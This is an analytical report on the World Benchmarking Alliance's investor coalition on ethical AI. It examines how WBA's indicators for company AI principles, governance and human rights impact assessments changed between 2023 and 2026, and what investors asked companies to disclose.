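Shareholder resolutions have limited power at the companies that matter most here. Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so other shareholders can embarrass management but can't outvote it. The process has also become harder in the US because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which used to referee disputes over which proposals a company could leave off the ballot, has largely withdrawn from that role. Companies told members of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility that they intended to exclude 84 of the members' 415 proposals. Amazon challenged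 a proposal about whether its AI sales match its own responsible AI policy, and Palantir challenged one asking for a human rights impact assessment. Investors outside the coalition had filed both.

Investors can also sell their shares. Storebrand Asset Management, a coalition member, excluded PDD Holdings because of the risk of human rights violations, according to a notice on the web page of its *A human-centred architecture for AI* (2024). PDD owns Pinduoduo, one of the nine companies that answered neither investors nor WBA. But Storebrand does not link the decision to AI or to the coalition, and an investor that sells its shares gives up its influence as a shareholder.

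WBA has not said when the coalition would escalate or against which companies. Its annual report, published in March 2026, lists the coalition's next priorities as stronger accountability, wider geographic reach, deeper benchmarking and contributions to global policy. It doesn't mention resolutions or approaches to boards, which WBA had called "essential" three months earlier. WBA also had fewer people to organise such a campaign because 49 staff left in 2025, when its funding fell.

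## How WBA judged whether principles were put into practice

WBA has used two tests to judge how companies apply their AI principles. It used the first, a draft, in September 2023 and September 2024. Over that year, the number of companies that explained how they applied their principles rose from eight to 29, and the number that reported human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) of AI rose from six to 16. WBA used the second test for its January 2026 results, and none of the 200 companies passed the part on HRIAs. The second test was much harder, so the drop from 16 to zero doesn't necessarily mean that companies' practices got worse.

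### The draft indicator

In the March 2023 edition of the benchmark, AI ethics was only part of a broader indicator on research and development. In its 2023 progress report, WBA tried out an indicator for AI alone. It had eight yes-or-no elements worth 0.25 points each, for a maximum score of 2. A company earned points if it:

- had public AI principles for the whole corporate group
- clearly committed itself to them
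- had written them itself
- published them in a standalone document
- included respect for human rights in them
- had a committee overseeing ethical AI
- described how it put the principles into practice, which WBA calls "operationalisation"
- carried out HRIAs focused on AI

Only the last three elements concern what a company does with its principles. A company with a good document and no procedures could still score 1.25 out of 2, so the separate counts are more useful than the total score. The table gives the 2023 counts and those from WBA's September 2024 data release, both also shown as shares of the companies that had principles.

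| Element | September 2023 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles | 52 | 71 |
| Human rights in the principles | 31 (60%) | 38 (54%) |
| Oversight committee | 19 (37%) | 41 (58%) |
| Operationalisation explained | 8 (15%) | 29 (41%) |
| AI-focused HRIAs | 6 (12%) | 16 (23%) |

The most encouraging result is the rise in companies explaining how they put their principles into practice. Their number grew by 21, while the number with principles grew by only 19, so at least a few companies that already had principles in 2023 must have started explaining how they used them. But WBA's criterion is only whether a company "describes" its procedures, which leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. Part of the increase could come from researchers interpreting the criterion slightly more generously in the second year.

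By contrast, the share of companies citing human rights fell, to 53% in 2024 by WBA's rounding, although their number rose by seven. If none of the original 31 companies stopped citing human rights, only seven of the 19 additional companies cited them. WBA's 2025 report wrongly states that the "subset" of companies citing human rights had "shrunk slightly". WBA cares about this element because human rights have an internationally agreed meaning, whereas each company can decide for itself what "fair" or "responsible" AI is.

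### The missing column in the 2023 table

The misplaced answers in WBA's 2023 table of companies matter most for HRIAs. The table has a "yes" under that heading for eight companies: Adobe, Alphabet, AT&T, Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and Telefónica. But according to WBA's text, only six companies conducted HRIAs, and eight explained how they put their principles into practice.

Moving the headings by one column makes the other totals match the text too, except that the count of standalone documents is off by one. The eight companies are therefore almost certainly those that explained operationalisation, and the table has no HRIA column. A second version of the PDF on WBA's website has the same answers under the same wrong headings.

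WBA's text names only three of the six companies with HRIAs: Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft and Telefónica, the three that earned full marks. Alphabet, Salesforce and SAP are not among the other three. They meet all seven of the other elements in the corrected table, so any of them would have earned full marks if WBA had found an HRIA there. Readers of the table as printed will credit these companies with assessments that WBA did not find.

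The corrected table also shows that having a committee is weak evidence that a company explained how it applied its principles. Of the 19 companies with a committee, 12 did not explain this, including IBM, Samsung and Sony. AT&T did, but WBA found no committee there.

### What investors asked for in Phase II

Investors had run into the same problem in their first year of meetings. Several companies described board committees responsible for AI, but investors could rarely tell which staff wrote the policies or how those staff could take a concern to the board. The few companies with outside advisory councils did not explain how much influence the councils had.

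Investors learned even less about AI that companies bought from or sold to others. Companies rarely explained how they vetted AI tools from suppliers, and few sellers thought they were responsible for checking how customers used their products. One large cloud company told investors that it avoided "controversial" uses such as biometrics, but it had no public principles, so outsiders could not know what it considered controversial.

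These findings shaped WBA's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024), which opened Phase II in February of that year. Investors with over USD 8.5 trillion under management asked companies to put in place and disclose four things:

- principles for the AI they develop, use or buy
- strong governance and oversight, covering suppliers and customers as well as the company itself
- the specific tools and programmes that apply the principles, down to individual products and services
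- impact assessments, especially HRIAs for high-risk uses

The statement set no deadlines and did not define how much disclosure would be enough. Investors got more detail from a list of questions and metrics, which WBA printed in the 2025 report. On governance, they could ask whether the oversight body included outside experts and could veto or change a product. On impact assessments, they looked for a regular process, input from the people affected, a published summary, and a link between the findings and what the company did next. For risk management, the list refers to a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

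The list also covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Investors wanted evidence that this testing was effective, with outside consultants involved where possible. This is a demanding request, because a company can easily report that it ran tests without revealing what they found or whether it fixed anything. Investors also wanted companies to work with universities, governments and other firms on shared test data and methods.

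Investors used the list flexibly, and some items suited only certain companies. Most items went well beyond what WBA scores. WBA has not published how many committees can veto a product or how many companies disclose red-teaming results. The coalition therefore has no figures on compliance with many of its Phase II requests.

### What counts as evidence: SAP

The 2025 report fills some of this gap with short case studies. One of the most detailed is about SAP, the German business software company. SAP's ethics policy covers every AI system the company develops or deploys, including those from partners. Its executive board is accountable for the effects, with support from a steering committee and an outside advisory panel. Every AI project must go through an ethics assessment, and SAP has reviewed about 1,500 cases "in recent years". It prohibits some uses, such as those that threaten personal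 freedom, and rejects projects that fail its standards.

This is much better evidence than a page of principles. It identifies who is responsible, what they review and roughly how often, and a journalist or shareholder could follow up on any of these claims. But it is largely SAP's own account, and WBA cites no outside check. WBA also does not report how many of the 1,500 cases SAP rejected or changed, which would be the most useful number. If SAP approved nearly all of them unaltered, the reviews may be a formality, or its staff may propose few risky projects.

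SAP also illustrates the difference between an ethics review and a human rights impact assessment (HRIA). It explained its procedures well enough to pass on operationalisation in 2023, but it must have missed the HRIA element. An ethics review checks a project against the company's own rules, whereas an HRIA starts from the people a product could harm and their rights.

Two telecom operators provide examples of principles applied to AI bought from suppliers, an area where investors had found little in 2023. Staff at Spark New Zealand must submit an assessment of a vendor's security, privacy and AI safety before buying a tool. Telstra in Australia waited to introduce Microsoft's Copilot assistant until the underlying model ran on servers in the region, and kept certain employees and customer data off it. The Telstra case is quite convincing because the company accepted a delay and a restriction,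 which it would have had little reason to do if its principles were only for show.

WBA also praised Alphabet for publishing its method of assessing AI risks, even though Alphabet had given investors little more than an acknowledgement in Phase II.

### The 2026 indicator

For the 2026 edition, WBA replaced the draft with five elements. Each counts for 20% of the AI score, as shown on Wikirate's *DIB-D.02* page, and a company gets either full credit for an element or none. WBA's January 2026 results were:

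| Element | Companies | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Group-level AI principles | 77 | 39% |
| Commitment to a regional or international AI framework | 38 | 19% |
| Respect for human rights in the principles | 41 | 21% |
| AI governance mechanisms explained | 24 | 12% |
| HRIAs for AI systems | 0 | 0% |

Together, the 200 companies met 180 of a possible 1,000 elements, for an average AI score of 18%. According to WBA's July 2026 policy brief, nearly 60% of the companies met no element, and fewer than 13% met three or more. Since 77 companies had principles, only a few companies without them can have met any element.

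The new scheme still gives most of the marks for what a company has written or endorsed, which three of the five elements cover. The other two, governance and human rights impact assessments, cover how the company applies its principles. Operationalisation is no longer a separate element.

Wikirate also hosts the research guidance for the human rights element, which requires the principles or related documents to mention human rights explicitly, or to draw on international human rights law or the United Nations' guiding principles for business. Phrases about human well-being, values or agency do not count, and neither does general opposition to harmful technology. Forty-one companies passed, equal to 53% of those with principles. That share is almost the same as in 2024, so the decline that worried WBA then seems to have levelled off.

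Results on human rights varied a lot by country. In WBA's July brief, 43% of Japanese companies passed this element, against 4% of Chinese ones. WBA assessed 33 companies in China, so one pass would be 3% and two would be 6%. The 4% figure must therefore contain a mistake, though very few Chinese companies passed in either case.

The governance result is harder to compare with earlier years. In 2024, WBA found that 41 companies had committees and 29 explained how they put their principles into practice, but in 2026 only 24 companies passed on governance. The element reads only "The company discloses its AI governance mechanisms" in WBA's 2026 methodology. Naming a committee was probably no longer enough, and WBA wanted companies to explain how their oversight works, since it seems unlikely that many companies dissolved their committees or deleted web pages about them.

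### Why HRIAs fell from 16 to zero

The result for human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) has a more extreme version of the same problem. In the draft indicator, WBA asked whether a company carried out AI-focused HRIAs, and an assessment of a single product or use could apparently qualify. According to the 2025 report, most of what companies had published by then covered narrow uses and often left out the scope or the results.

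To meet the 2026 element, a company must conduct HRIAs of "the AI systems it develops or uses", and it gets no credit for meeting the element in part. In January, WBA said it required "comprehensive" assessments and described its criteria as "strengthened". Some companies still claimed to do HRIAs, but WBA found they rarely disclosed the scope, the groups affected, the AI functions covered or the results.

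The 16 companies from 2024 may therefore have carried on as before, or even improved, and still failed in 2026. A few may also have stopped. WBA could find out by rescoring the 2024 documents under the new rule, but it has not published such a comparison. Its January article also did not mention the earlier figure of 16, so a reader who finds both numbers could easily conclude that companies had abandoned the practice.

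Microsoft came closest to passing, with a human rights impact assessment of technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies. Shareholders had raised concerns that government agencies were using Microsoft's products to commit human rights abuses, particularly against Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. In response, Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to do the assessment independently and published the outcome. In its 2025 report, WBA praised the published version for its clear scope and method and its detailed findings and recommendations.

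WBA does not explain why Microsoft's human rights impact assessment (HRIA) fell short in 2026. The reason is probably that it covers one type of customer and leaves out most of the AI that Microsoft develops and sells. In the headline summary of the January results, however, WBA wrongly stated that none of the companies disclose the results of their HRIAs, a month after it had praised Microsoft for doing so. The body of the article gives the narrower, accurate finding that no company showed proof of comprehensive assessments.

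A test that every company fails also gives Microsoft the same mark as a company that has never considered the subject, so investors can't use it to tell which company is ahead. WBA's usual reason for scoring missing information as zero is also weaker here, because no other company had published what this element requires. In 2024, WBA itself had called the lack of clear guidelines for human rights impact assessments of AI "a major obstacle". Partial credit for scope, affected groups and results would have shown companies what to publish next.

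WBA reported some progress outside the five elements, finding that far more companies now acknowledge AI as a material risk than in 2023, though it gave no number. If that is right, fewer companies can tell investors that AI doesn't matter to their business.

### Two outside measurements

Two other projects broadly support WBA's findings, although neither is fully independent of the coalition. The first is the Ranking Digital Rights Index, which assesses how large technology companies treat their users' rights. In December 2025, WBA cited the index's 2025 edition as evidence of stagnation on long-standing problems and some "dramatic downturns". A month later, it reported that the same edition had found detailed new policies on algorithms and better transparency about them overall. Both can be true, since a company can explain its algorithms better while neglecting older problems.

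The index has several links to the coalition. Investors added some of its questions to their own in a few company dialogues, and two researchers who had helped develop its methods taught sessions for coalition members. WBA also consulted the index's methodology when designing the 2026 benchmark, to avoid measuring the same things twice. Because the two projects measure different things, the index can't confirm WBA's counts.

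The second project is the AI Company Data Initiative, which gathers information that companies volunteer about how they use and govern AI. In the foreword to Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), the foundation's chief executive writes that AI adoption is "clearly outpacing governance" and that companies lack the necessary systems. The initiative covers businesses of different sizes in many sectors, so the problem is probably not confined to WBA's 200 technology companies. The initiative's data may even understate the problem, because companies that volunteer such information are likely to be more careful than average. However, the foundation is a civil society member of the coalition, so it is not a neutral source.

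### WBA's plans

In 2026, WBA began to look at the effects of AI on workers. For its July brief, it searched the AI disclosures of the same 200 companies for any mention of employment. Only 26 companies mentioned it, 13 linked AI to retraining, and one, Deutsche Telekom, stated explicitly that AI might displace jobs. WBA wants reporting standard-setters to add AI to their existing rules on workforce disclosure, and it urged investors to treat a company's assessment of which jobs AI will affect as a sign of good governance.

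The same month, WBA argued in *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) that one-off assessments are not enough because AI systems change quickly. It called for continuous monitoring, human oversight and consultation with the people affected, alongside HRIAs. This would require more of companies than the existing HRIA test, which none of them had passed.

WBA is also developing a new framework, the Integrated Transition Assessment. It plans to assess responsible AI mainly under the framework's social pillar because it considers AI's most significant effects to be on people. AI would then be grouped with workers' rights, discrimination and access to remedy, instead of with open-source software and support for start-ups. WBA has not said whether it will keep the five elements. Its 2024 methodology schedules the next full results for early 2028. If WBA changes the criteria again before then, it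 should score at least some companies under both versions so that readers can tell whether scores changed because of the companies or the criteria.
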